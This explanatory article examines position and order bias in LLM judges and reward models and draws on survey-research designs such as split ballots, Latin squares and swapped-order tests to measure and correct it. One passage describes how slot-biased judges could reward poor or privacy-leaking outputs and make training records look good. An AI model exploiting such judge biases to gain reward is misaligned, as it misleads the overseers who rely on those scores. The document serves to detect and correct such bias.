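# Order effects in AI judges and reward models, and what survey methods can correct

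## How AI judges and reward models compare answers, and where order enters

An LLM judge is a large language model that takes a question, some instructions and one or more answers from other language models, and scores the answers or picks the better of two. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, check what AI systems do, and produce training data for new models, because a judge costs much less than a human reader.

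An AI judge reads its material as a single text, so when it compares two answers, one has to come first. Some judges change their verdict when the answers are swapped. An order effect is any change in a judgment that comes only from the order of the material. Survey researchers found such effects in people decades ago and developed survey designs to counter them.

### Three ways of judging

Most work with LLM judges uses one of three formats, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

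In pointwise judging, the model grades a single answer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, calls for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the number. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks three or more answers or just picks the best. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, turns such a ranking into scores. If the judge ranks four answers in the order B, D, A, C, then B gets 4 points, D 3, A 2 and C 1.

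The choice of format depends on what the verdict is for. A teacher marking a mathematics solution needs a grade that means something on its own, so *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' work, uses pointwise scoring. Someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots wrote the better poem can ask for a comparison instead. The formats also differ in how many calls to the judge they need. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of answers for pointwise scoring and with the square of that number for pairwise comparison, while listwise ranking always takes one call. For 16 answers, that means 16 pointwise calls, 120 pairwise calls (one for each possible pair) or one long listwise call.

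Order effects are easiest to see in pairwise judging. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a typical prompt. The model receives instructions to act as an impartial judge, then the client's question, then the responses of "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B" in that order, each between a start line and an end line. It must reply with a short critique and a letter. Whoever fills in the template decides which answer goes first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the task as a function from an instruction and a pair of responses to a choice between them. Such a function can return a different winner for (X, Y) than for (Y, X).

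### From preferences to a training signal

Developers also use comparisons to train models. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a book-length introduction to it. RLHF has three main steps.

First, developers collect preferences. They take a prompt, have a model write two answers, and ask a labeller which is better. The labeller can be a person or another AI model. When it is an AI model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write that AI labels are attractive because they save human labour, but count position bias among their weaknesses. Each judgment is stored as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Unless someone also records the order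 of the answers, the data don't show which one the labeller saw first.

Second, they fit a reward model to these records so that it can predict preferences for answers that no labeller has seen. Third, they train the policy, the model that is learning to answer. The policy writes answers, the reward model grades them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model grades highly, even when the grade is mistaken.

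The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It gives each item a score s, and the probability that X beats Y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

Suppose answer X has a score of 1.5 and answer Y a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so X should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses an equivalent form to place texts on a scale. This form gives each item a positive strength, here exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 for X and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for Y. An item's chance of winning is its share of the total, so X's is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), again about 0.73. The log-odds (the logarithm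 of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the score difference, here 1.

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it until the chosen answers score above the rejected ones. The usual penalty for each recorded pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the winner. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if X won and 1.31 if Y did, so surprising verdicts change the scores the most. This is sensible when a surprising verdict reflects something about the answers, but less so when Y won because it came first.

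The basic formula has no term for order, so it gives X the same 73% chance of being chosen in either slot. If the labeller's choices depend on the slot, the fitting procedure can only attribute that dependence to the answers themselves or to random noise. Analysts can add a term for order. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data-science agents from users' choices between two analyses, includes one for position preference. The formula also simplifies human preferences in other ways. *Lecture 8* points out that they depend on context and framing, drift over time and can be circular, and a single score per answer allows for none of this.

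### Reward models that see one answer and reward models that see two

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. A pairwise reward model takes a prompt and two answers and returns the preferred answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes these as R(p, τ) = r and R(p, τ₁, τ₂) = τ*, where p is the prompt, each τ is an answer and τ* is the preferred one. Only the pairwise model receives answers in an order, so only it can favour an answer for its position when grading. A scalar model can still have learned from labels that depended on order.

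Scalar models are typically "discriminative", meaning developers replace a language model's word-predicting output with a layer that produces one number. Pairwise models are often "generative", meaning they write out their verdict as text, as an LLM judge does. The same generative model can serve as a judge or a reward model, depending on whether its verdicts are used for a leaderboard or for training.

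Nvidia's report on its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a pairwise reward model that reads the conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate responses, reasons about the responses' strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better), which breaks the tie if the helpfulness scores are equal. For example, if both responses get 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first gains 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 and ends at 5.5, while the second loses 1.5 and ends at 2.5. The model being trained writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, which is too much computation, so Nvidia arranges the responses in a ring and compares each only with the next. Each response is therefore judged twice, once in the first position and once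 in the second, and its reward starts from the average of the two scores. The later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs.

Other training runs use the judge's choice without turning it into a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had judges read two stories and output "A" or "B", then trained the policy on the winner and the loser. They asked for a verdict in both orders and threw out pairs where the two verdicts favored different stories.

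Whether the order of answers can matter depends on how many texts are in the prompt, whatever the format of the output, so the label "pointwise" can mislead. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call their reward model pointwise because it gives each response its own score from 1 to 10. But the model can read several responses together before scoring any of them, so order can matter, and the researchers shuffle the responses first when they sample repeated judgments. Similarly, in one of the baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge grades a single response but has a reference answer beside it.

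### The places where order can enter

The order of the two answers is the best-known place, but a judge's prompt has at least four others.

The usual template labels the first answer "A" and the second "B", so a judge that leans towards the first slot gives the same verdicts as one that leans towards the letter A. To tell these two biases apart, an evaluator has to break the pairing, for example by labeling the first answer "B".

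A prompt can also list the points on its score scale from worst to best or from best to worst, and a judge may favour points near one end of the list. In the Nemotron ranking score, low numbers mean that the first response is better, so a judge that tends to give low numbers would look exactly like one that prefers the first slot.

Criteria also have an order. The judge prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) contains two responses and a numbered list of criteria, and the judge must answer "A", "B" or a tie on each criterion, in list order. A language model writes its output from left to right, so the first four verdicts are part of its input when it writes the fifth. The prompt also includes an instruction not to infer quality from position, but whether a judge follows it has to be measured.

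Finally, order enters through what the judge has already seen. Developers often put worked examples with correct verdicts before the pair they want judged. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* describes this as calibrating the model towards the desired style of decision. Developers may also send many items in one long conversation to save money. In both cases, the earlier items stay in the context and can shift the verdict on the current one.

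Surveys have similar order effects. A response-order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the answer options, and a question-order effect is a change caused by earlier questions. A pointwise judge has only one answer in its prompt, so answer position can't affect its score, but the order of the scale points, and of any criteria or earlier items, still could.

### One pair in both orders

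The simplest check for order effects is to have the judge compare the same pair of answers twice. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) send the judge a prompt, then send it again with the two answers swapped. If the judge cannot declare a tie, there are four possible outcomes for answers X and Y.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Winners | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
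| A | B | X, then X | X wins in both slots |
| B | A | Y, then Y | Y wins in both slots |
| A | A | X, then Y | flip, first slot wins twice |
| B | B | Y, then X | flip, second slot wins twice |

Shi and colleagues use the term primacy for a preference for the first slot and recency for a preference for the second.

A judge can flip its verdict when the answers swap places even if it has no order bias. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same judge can give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt. Suppose a judge favors X, picking it 70% of the time in either position, and compares the pair once in each order. It picks X both times with probability 0.49 and Y both times with probability 0.09, so it flips on the remaining 42% of such pairs through repetition noise alone.

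A second invented judge ignores the answers and outputs "A" 90% of the time. It flips on 82% of pairs, with the first slot winning both times in 81% of pairs and the second slot winning both times in 1%. The first judge's flips split evenly, at 21% of pairs each way. The direction of the flips is therefore better evidence of a lean toward one slot than their number is. The position effect β measures that lean on the same log-odds scale as the Bradley–Terry scores.

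Repeating the identical prompt separates chance from order effects more directly. Shi and colleagues define repetition stability as the share of repeated trials that give the most common verdict, averaged over prompts. Seven "A" verdicts and three "B" verdicts on one prompt give it a score of 0.7. If a judge is nearly perfectly stable on each prompt and still changes its winner after a swap, chance is a poor explanation. A judge may also reliably favour the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others. These order effects are real on individual pairs but may cancel out over the whole set.

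Noise and bias need different remedies. Collecting more verdicts on the same prompt averages out noise but leaves bias unchanged, and makes the bias easier to mistake for a finding.

For oversight, the worst case is a judge whose verdict depends only on the order of the answers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a pairwise reward model on human judgments about privacy, then uses it to reward AI agents for handling personal information properly. If such a model always output "A", whichever answer came first, its verdict would carry no information about which answer leaked private data. Yet it would look like any other verdict and might come with fluent reasons. A partial bias toward one position destroys only part of the information, and does the most harm when the answers are close in quality.

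The effect on training depends on how answers are assigned to slots. If the assignment is random, a judge of this kind rewards the leaking answer half the time, and the policy learns nothing about privacy from it. Fixed slots are worse. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training a large commercial model with a reward of 1 for an output that the judge finds at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. If a trainer with this rule always put the new output in the slot the judge favours, poor outputs would receive a reward of 1, and the training record would show a model doing well.

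## What survey research found about order and the designs it built

People choosing from a list of options in a survey sometimes favour the early ones (primacy) or the late ones (recency), the same effects that Shi and colleagues measure in AI judges, though many experiments find neither. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) wrote that nobody had clearly specified when to expect either effect, and that the field had many apparently inconsistent findings. Some of the confusion comes from mixing surveys in which people read the options with surveys in which they hear them.

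### Reading a list and hearing one

In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) predicted primacy for lists that people read and recency for lists that people hear. Someone reading a printed card thinks most about the first options, which also set the standard for judging the rest. By the bottom of the card, the reader's mind is full of thoughts about earlier options. People tend to look for reasons to pick an option rather than reject it, so an option benefits from extra thought. On the telephone, the interviewer interrupts thought about the first option by reading the second. The longest pause comes after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory.

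Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction about reading with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities that a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the standard list and 446 who saw the same list upside down. Five of the qualities show the pattern:

| Quality | Place on standard card | Chose it | Place on reversed card | Chose it |
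|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Honesty | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from fifth most popular to eleventh when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. Being a good student rose from twelfth to seventh when it moved from the bottom to the top. Honesty lost 17 points but still came first on both cards, so order can change much of a ranking without changing the top item, if that item's lead is large enough. When the interviewers then asked for the three *least* important qualities, order hardly mattered. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people knew the list by then and had fewer options left to consider.

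Order also affected the pattern behind the answers less than it affected the percentages. Statistically, the 13 qualities fall along one dimension, from valuing conformity to valuing self-direction, and each quality reflected that dimension equally well on both cards. The dimension's correlation with income was less stable, at −0.27 with the standard card and −0.46 with the reversed one, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

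There is much more evidence on options that people hear. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls of 1995 to 2000. Each question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in reverse order. In 19.2% of the experiments, people chose an option significantly more often when they heard it last. In 1.8%, they chose it significantly more often when they heard it first (primacy), which is no more than chance would produce.

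Moving an option from first to last raised its share by an average of 2.19 percentage points across all 548 experiments. That is small, and about four in five experiments showed no significant effect. But with two options, whatever one gains the other loses, so the gap between them moves by more than four points, which can change which option comes out ahead in a close contest.

### Settling for an acceptable option

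Satisficing, an idea that Krosnick and Alwin take from the economist Herbert Simon, can account for both directions. A person who satisfices stops looking once an option is good enough, instead of comparing them all to find the best. This is a sensible way to save effort in a survey, because a hasty answer has no consequences for the respondent. On a printed card, the first acceptable option is likely to be near the top. On the telephone, people start with the option they have in mind when the interviewer stops talking, which is usually the last one. Holbrook and colleagues describe a mild form of satisficing in which people still interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and report it, but look mainly for reasons to agree and stop early.

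If this is right, order should matter most when the question is hard, when the respondent finds such questions difficult, and when the respondent is tired or bored. The Gallup experiments fit most of this. Average recency was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had, and 0.57 among people with at least some college education. Recency was about 1.9 points higher when the options were full sentences rather than single words. Each earlier question added about 0.03 points, so a question with 50 others before it would show about 1.5 points more recency than the opening question.

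The card experiment gave a similar result. Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had no college education and low vocabulary scores with people who had some college and high scores. In the first group, order significantly changed the popularity of all six qualities at the ends of the list, compared with only one of the six in the second group, although part of that contrast comes from the sizes of the two groups. The findings on age fit the theory less well. Working memory declines in old age, yet Holbrook and colleagues found almost the same recency effect in people over and under 65.

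Wording can also change the effect. A question that opens "Which of the following..." makes people wait for the whole list. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so some people start forming an answer before they hear any options. Questions of this second type showed about 1.5 points less recency. In recordings of interviewers, Holbrook and colleagues found a slightly longer pause after such an opening sentence (0.38 seconds) than between the options of a question that runs straight through (0.32 seconds). This is weak support for the explanation because the recordings covered only one question of each type.

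A smaller recency effect does not necessarily mean that people answered more carefully. Some people may match the first option to the answer they have already formed, while others choose the last one they heard. These tendencies can cancel out, so the average effect can be zero even when many answers depend on order.

### When an earlier question changes a later answer

Question-order effects work differently, because the earlier material is a question the respondent has already answered. The standard example is a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997, which *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) uses to introduce the subject. Interviewers asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. They asked half of the sample about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

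In the half of the sample asked about Clinton first, 50% trusted him, and in the half asked about Gore first, 68% trusted Gore. When each man came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3. This is an assimilation effect, in which the answer to the later question moves towards the answer to the earlier one, whereas in a contrast effect it moves away.

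*Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) presents this poll with three others that the pollster David Moore published alongside it in 2002. In each row below, the percentages separated by a slash are for the two people or groups in the order named.

| Pair of questions | When asked first | When asked second | Gap in points | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton / Gore honest? | 50% / 68% | 57% / 60% | 18, then 3 | Assimilation |
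| Is Gingrich / Dole honest? | 41% / 60% | 33% / 64% | 19, then 31 | Contrast |
| Do many or almost all white people dislike Black people / Black people dislike white people? | 41% / 46% | 53% / 56% | 5, then 3 | Both rise |
| Should Pete Rose / Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 64% / 45% | 52% / 33% | 19, then 19 | Both fall |

Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were both leading Republicans, just as Clinton and Gore were both leading Democrats, so a pollster would have had no obvious reason to expect contrast in one case and assimilation in the other. In the two lower rows, whether the order effect matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Order moved support for both baseball players by 12 points and left the gap between them unchanged. A researcher can ignore that shift when asking only which player has more support, but not when asking whether a majority supports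 Jackson's or Rose's eligibility.

A sense of fairness can produce much larger shifts. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. Among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said so. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to a norm of evenhandedness, in which people who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to refuse it to the other. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser called such shifts "consistency" effects, which *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) lists alongside their "contrast" effects.

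The norm can also lower support. In a 1947 poll of Americans, 23% would let labour unions contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, but 16% would when it came after the same question about businesses. Support for letting businesses contribute rose from 14% when that question came first to 24% when it came second. When people reach the second question, they seem to remember that the two groups are rivals and ought to get the same treatment.

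### The split-ballot experiment

To show that question order caused a difference, a pollster has to rule out other causes. Suppose a politician's favourable rating is 20% in a poll that first asks about a popular rival, and 40% in a poll a month later that first asks about an unpopular one. The earlier questions may explain the increase, but so may news events between the two polls.

The split-ballot experiment solves this problem by running both orders at once. George Gallup routinely included such tests in his polls, according to Gallup, the company he founded. Schuman and Presser made them the basis of a 1981 book on how the form of a question affects its answers. The procedure has four steps:

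1. Write two versions of the questionnaire that differ only in the order under study.
2. Let chance decide which version each respondent gets.
3. Interview both groups over the same period and in the same way.
4. Compare the two groups' answers, and check whether the difference is larger than sampling error would explain.

Schuman and Presser's best-known example is a pair of questions from 1979 about legal abortion. One asked about a married woman who does not want any more children, and the other about a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. When the question about the married woman came first, 60.7% said that she should be able to have an abortion, compared with 48.1% when it came second. A gap of 12.6 points would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. Answers to the question about a birth defect differed by only one point between the two orders.

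Each person answered in only one order, so the experiment can't identify whose answers depended on the order. But a net gap of 12.6 points means that at least 12.6% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The true share is higher if some people would have changed their answers in the opposite direction.

The design depends on random assignment in step 2. In the child-qualities experiment, assignment was not purely random, and people who got the standard card were better educated than those who got the reversed one. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. In another survey, the same flaw could just as easily produce a false order effect.

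Stark and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples in 12 countries. Support for the married woman's right to an abortion was significantly lower in 12 of the 14 when the question came second. In one American sample it dropped from 65.0% to 54.8%, much as in 1979, and in both German samples it dropped by nearly 21 points. Japan showed no effect.

The cause is less certain than the effect. One theory, subtraction, is that people who have just answered a question about birth defects take the later question to be about all the *other* reasons a woman might have. Another, perceptual contrast, is that not wanting more children seems a weaker reason after a grave one, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Both theories require people to consider a birth defect a much better reason than not wanting more children. Neither explains well why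 the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which Stark and colleagues had classed as not meeting that condition.

### Why weak opinions are not enough

Weak opinions probably don't explain all of these order effects. They may explain some, since a respondent who has never thought about an issue still has to answer and may rely on the order of the material. But the abortion results are hard to explain this way, because many people hold firm views on abortion, and the order of two questions still changed the answers of at least one American in eight. Direct comparisons between people with strong and weak attitudes have not consistently supported this explanation either.

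The two kinds of order effect also differ in how they relate to education. Recency in the telephone experiments was concentrated among people with less schooling, but Stark and colleagues found no such pattern for question order in questions about abortion or campaign contributions. This makes sense if the effects have different causes, since choosing the last option heard saves effort, while adjusting a second answer in light of the first takes some.

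Question order sometimes affects only part of the population. When Gallup varied the order of questions on affirmative action for women and for racial minorities, only white men's answers changed. An average for the whole sample would have understated the effect on white men and wrongly suggested an effect on everyone else.

### Randomization, rotation and the Latin square

A split ballot measures an order effect. Pollsters who only want to keep the effect out of their totals use counterbalancing, spreading the possible orders across the sample so that no item benefits overall. Holbrook and colleagues advise survey organizations to do this routinely, but say the vast majority don't.

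The simplest method is randomization, which draws a new order by chance for every respondent. With two options and 100 respondents, about 50 will hear each option first, though a split of 45 to 55 would not be unusual. Rotation assigns the orders by a schedule, so exactly 50 hear each option first. But the schedule may line up with a pattern in the interview list. If a pollster alternates the orders and the list alternates between husbands and wives, all the husbands will get one order and all the wives the other. Assigning the scheduled orders to people at random avoids this.

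With more than two items, the number of possible orders grows quickly. Four items have 24 orders, and the 13 qualities on the child card have more than six billion. A Latin square is a small set of orders in which every item appears once in every place. For items A, B, C and D, four orders are enough:

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
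| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

A researcher divides the sample at random into four equal groups and gives each group one row. If appearing first adds five points to an item's score, each item gets those points in a quarter of the sample, so no item gains an advantage over the others.

This square balances places but not neighbours. B comes straight after A in three of the four rows, so if A makes whatever follows it look bad, B suffers more than C or D. The following square fixes that:

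| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this design, every item still appears once in each position, and it also directly follows every other item exactly once. This makes it the better choice for question order, where the preceding item causes the problem.

Pollsters often say "rotation" when they simply reverse the list for half of the sample. Mystery Pollster's *Ideology as a Diagnostic, Part III* describes how Gallup asks people for their political views. Half of the sample hears the categories from "very conservative" to "very liberal", and the other half hears them in reverse. Reversal suits a scale like this because shuffling its points would make it confusing. With only two options, reversal is also a complete Latin square.

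Reversing a long unordered list for half of the sample doesn't fully correct order effects. On the child card, the first three qualities and the last three each appear in the top three places for half of the sample, but the seven in between never do. If most of the benefit goes to those places, averaging the results from the two cards still leaves the middle qualities at a disadvantage.

Randomizing the order for every respondent balances the order effect across a sample, but Krosnick and Alwin note that this turns the effect into unreliability, meaning random error in the answers, and leaves each individual response as distorted as before. If a respondent would have picked a different quality from the reversed card, their answer still depends on which card they saw, and the record doesn't show which answers were affected this way.

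The balanced total also needs careful interpretation. In the Clinton–Gore poll, pooling the two halves gives about 53.5% for Clinton and 64% for Gore, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap was 18 points when people judged each man first and 3 points when they had just judged the other. The pooled figures are a fair average of the two situations but describe neither, so nobody can call them the true levels of trust without first deciding which situation counts.

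### Names on a ballot

Elections have the same problem. The candidate listed first on a ballot often gets a slightly larger share of the vote, and this advantage is usually greater when voters know little about the candidates or the ballot shows no party labels. Some American states, including Ohio and California, therefore rotate the names so that different candidates are listed first in different areas.

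Suppose 5% of voters pick whichever name is on top, and the other 95% prefer Smith to Jones by 52 to 48. If Jones is on top everywhere, Jones gets 45.6% from the voters with a preference and 5% from the rest, and wins with 50.6%. If each name is on top of half the ballots, the votes of the 5% split evenly and Smith wins with 51.9%. Rotation produces the right winner, but 5% of the votes still depend only on the order, and they pull the result slightly towards a tie, from the 52% Smith would have had without them. The design also works only if the areas are comparable. If Jones's name is on top where turnout is higher, Jones keeps some of the advantage.

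Order can affect responses in more ways on ranked-choice ballots, where voters number several candidates by preference. Atsusaka (2023), in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, ran survey experiments on three such elections in 2022: Oakland's for mayor and Alaska's for the US House and Senate. Ballot order affected the rankings, but earlier theories of a bonus for the top name could not fully explain how. Atsusaka found evidence that some people fill in the ballot in a geometric pattern instead of ranking the candidates by preference. Numbering the names straight down the page would be one such pattern. Randomizing the ballot order would spread these rankings evenly over the candidates, but they would still contain no information about whom the voter prefers.

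### Estimating how much of an answer comes from its form

Balancing leaves the error in the answers, so it helps to know how much there is. In 2004, Saris, Satorra and Coenders proposed the split-ballot multitrait-multimethod design to estimate it. The design applies to any feature of a question's form, including order.

In the older multitrait-multimethod design, researchers ask about several opinions ("traits") in several forms ("methods"). They might ask how satisfied people are with the economy, the government and the health service, and put each question in three forms, making nine questions: with a scale from best to worst, with a scale from worst to best, and with numbers only. If answers agree more closely when the questions share a form, the extra agreement comes from the form.

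A common version of the model has two steps:

answer = r × T + random error

T = v × opinion + m × method

T is the stable part of a person's answer to one form of the question. When the answer, T, the opinion and the method effect are each scaled to a variance of 1, r² is the question's reliability and v² is its validity. The method's share of T is m² = 1 − v². If r² is 0.8 and v² is 0.9 for every question, 72% of the variation in answers reflects people's opinions (0.8 × 0.9), 8% reflects the form (0.8 × 0.1) and 20% is random error. Answers to two questions with the same form would then have a correlation of 0.08 even if the opinions were unrelated.

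In *Effects of response scale, order and position on data quality*, Scherpenzeel and Saris (1992) used the older design to study how the choice of response scale, the order of the scales and a question's position in the questionnaire affect data quality. The study was part of a research project in 15 countries.

The drawback is that every respondent has to answer nearly the same question three times. The book chapter *Split-Ballot Multitrait–Multimethod Designs* explains that people get bored and answer less seriously, or remember their earlier answers and repeat them. The repetition can therefore create its own order effect. Researchers can leave more time between the repetitions or, as in the 2004 design, use fewer of them. In that design, the researcher splits the sample at random and gives each group only two of the three forms. With three groups, one answers forms 1 and 2, another forms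 2 and 3, and the last forms 1 and 3, so the sample covers every pair. The researcher then fits one model to all the groups together.

A cheaper version uses only two groups and leaves out one of the pairs. Satorra (2018), in *The Pooled Data Approach for the Estimation of Split-Ballot Multitrait–Multimethod Experiments*, reports that calculations for this version often failed to reach an answer or gave impossible ones. This was a serious problem because the European Social Survey had used the approach in many experiments on its questions. Simulations in *The split-ballot multitrait-multimethod approach* (2011) showed that three groups work better, although two can be enough under some conditions. Saris, Oberski and colleagues (2011), in *The development of the program SQP 2.0*, describe software that uses such experiments to predict the quality of a survey question.

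These estimates apply to a question and a population. A researcher who knows that 8% of the variation in answers comes from the form can correct the correlation between two opinions, but can't tell how far the form moved any one respondent's answer.

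## Measuring an order effect in an AI judge

An evaluator can show an AI judge the same two answers in both orders, using a new request for each order, so each pair serves as its own control. This works because nothing from the first request carries over to the second. Survey researchers use a split ballot, which gives the two orders to different people, because someone who has just answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time.

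Unlike a split ballot, this swapped-order experiment shows which verdicts changed and in which direction. It also estimates the order effect more precisely for the same number of calls to the judge. Suppose a judge always repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, but on 10% of pairs it picks whichever answer comes first. With 400 calls, a split ballot covers 400 pairs, half in each order, and estimates this 10-point effect with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Using the same 400 calls to judge 200 pairs in both orders reduces the margin to about 4 points.

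### The swapped-order experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers like those the judge will meet in use, and draw by chance which answer of each pair comes first in the starting order.
2. Send each pair in its starting order and then in the swapped order, as two separate requests, with the same judge version, instructions and settings.
3. Send the starting prompt again, unchanged.
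4. Record which slot the judge chose and which answer was in it.
5. Decide in advance how to count ties and replies without a verdict.

The requests in step 2 have to be separate. Otherwise, the first verdict would stay in the context, and the evaluator would also be measuring a question-order effect. With three or more answers, Shi and colleagues take the orders from a Latin square.

Step 3 measures repetition noise. Many evaluators skip it because they set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that they still changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, depending on the judge. He recommends at least five runs. Shi and colleagues ran three trials on a sample of their pairs.

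Mistakes in steps 4 and 5 can create or erase an order effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that some datasets relabel the preferred answer as "A" in every record, which destroys the information about slots. Ties can create a false order effect. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the two probabilities were equal, three of the eight models always returned the option shown first. Counting those replies as verdicts would have made ties look like a preference for the first slot, so the researchers left them out. Liu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each answer.

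### The measures, on one example

Take a judge with a position effect β of 1 and a pair in which answer X is slightly better than answer Y, by a quality gap x of 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the position effect adds to the log-odds of choosing X when X comes first and subtracts from them when X comes second (judge sensitivity is 1 here, so it drops out):

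X first: P(X wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4 + 1))) = 80.2%

X second: P(X wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4 − 1))) = 35.4%

The better answer, X, wins 80.2% of the time from the first slot and 35.4% from the second. If the two verdicts are independent, the first slot wins both times with probability 0.802 × 0.646 = 51.8%, and the second slot does with probability 0.198 × 0.354 = 7.0%. X wins in both orders 28.4% of the time, and Y does 12.8% of the time. Every common measure of the order effect summarizes these figures.

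| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| First-slot rate | Share of verdicts for the first answer, over both orders | 72.4% |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs with a different winner after the swap | 58.8% |
| Position consistency | Share of pairs with the same winner in both orders | 41.2% |
| Preference fairness | Direction of the flips, from −1 (all to the first slot) to 1 (all to the second) | −0.45 |
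| Repetition stability | Share of the most common verdict when the same prompt is repeated many times | 0.72 |
| Per-order accuracy | Share of correct verdicts in one order | 80.2% or 35.4% |
| Both-orders accuracy | Share of pairs judged correctly in both orders | 28.4% |

Shi and colleagues' three measures are position consistency, preference fairness and repetition stability. To compute preference fairness, which has the most complicated definition, they multiply the number of second-slot flips (r) by its share of all flips, subtract the same product for first-slot flips (p), and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. The unscaled score is (r² − p²) / (r + p), which simplifies to r − p. Preference fairness is therefore the share of pairs that flip to the second slot minus the share that flip to the first, here 7.0% − 51.8%. Its sign is the opposite of β's.

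The first-slot rate contains the same information. Pairs with a consistent winner contribute one first-slot verdict and one second-slot verdict, so only flips can move the rate away from 50%. It equals 50% plus half the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip, or 50% + 44.8%/2 = 72.4%. This holds only if every pair appears in both orders. If good answers come first more often in a dataset, the first-slot rate rises even with an unbiased judge, so Liu and colleagues also calculate it on matched swaps alone.

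Average per-order accuracy and both-orders accuracy are easy to confuse. On a flipped pair the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracies in the two orders sum to one, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes. A flip therefore adds half a correct verdict to the average and nothing to both-orders accuracy. For this judge the average is 28.4% + 58.8%/2 = 57.8%, so one evaluator could report 58% accuracy and another 28% for the same verdicts. The baselines also differ, since a judge that tosses a coin averages 50% but gets 25% on both-orders accuracy, and one that always outputs "A" averages 50% but gets zero.

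### Why a flip rate alone misleads
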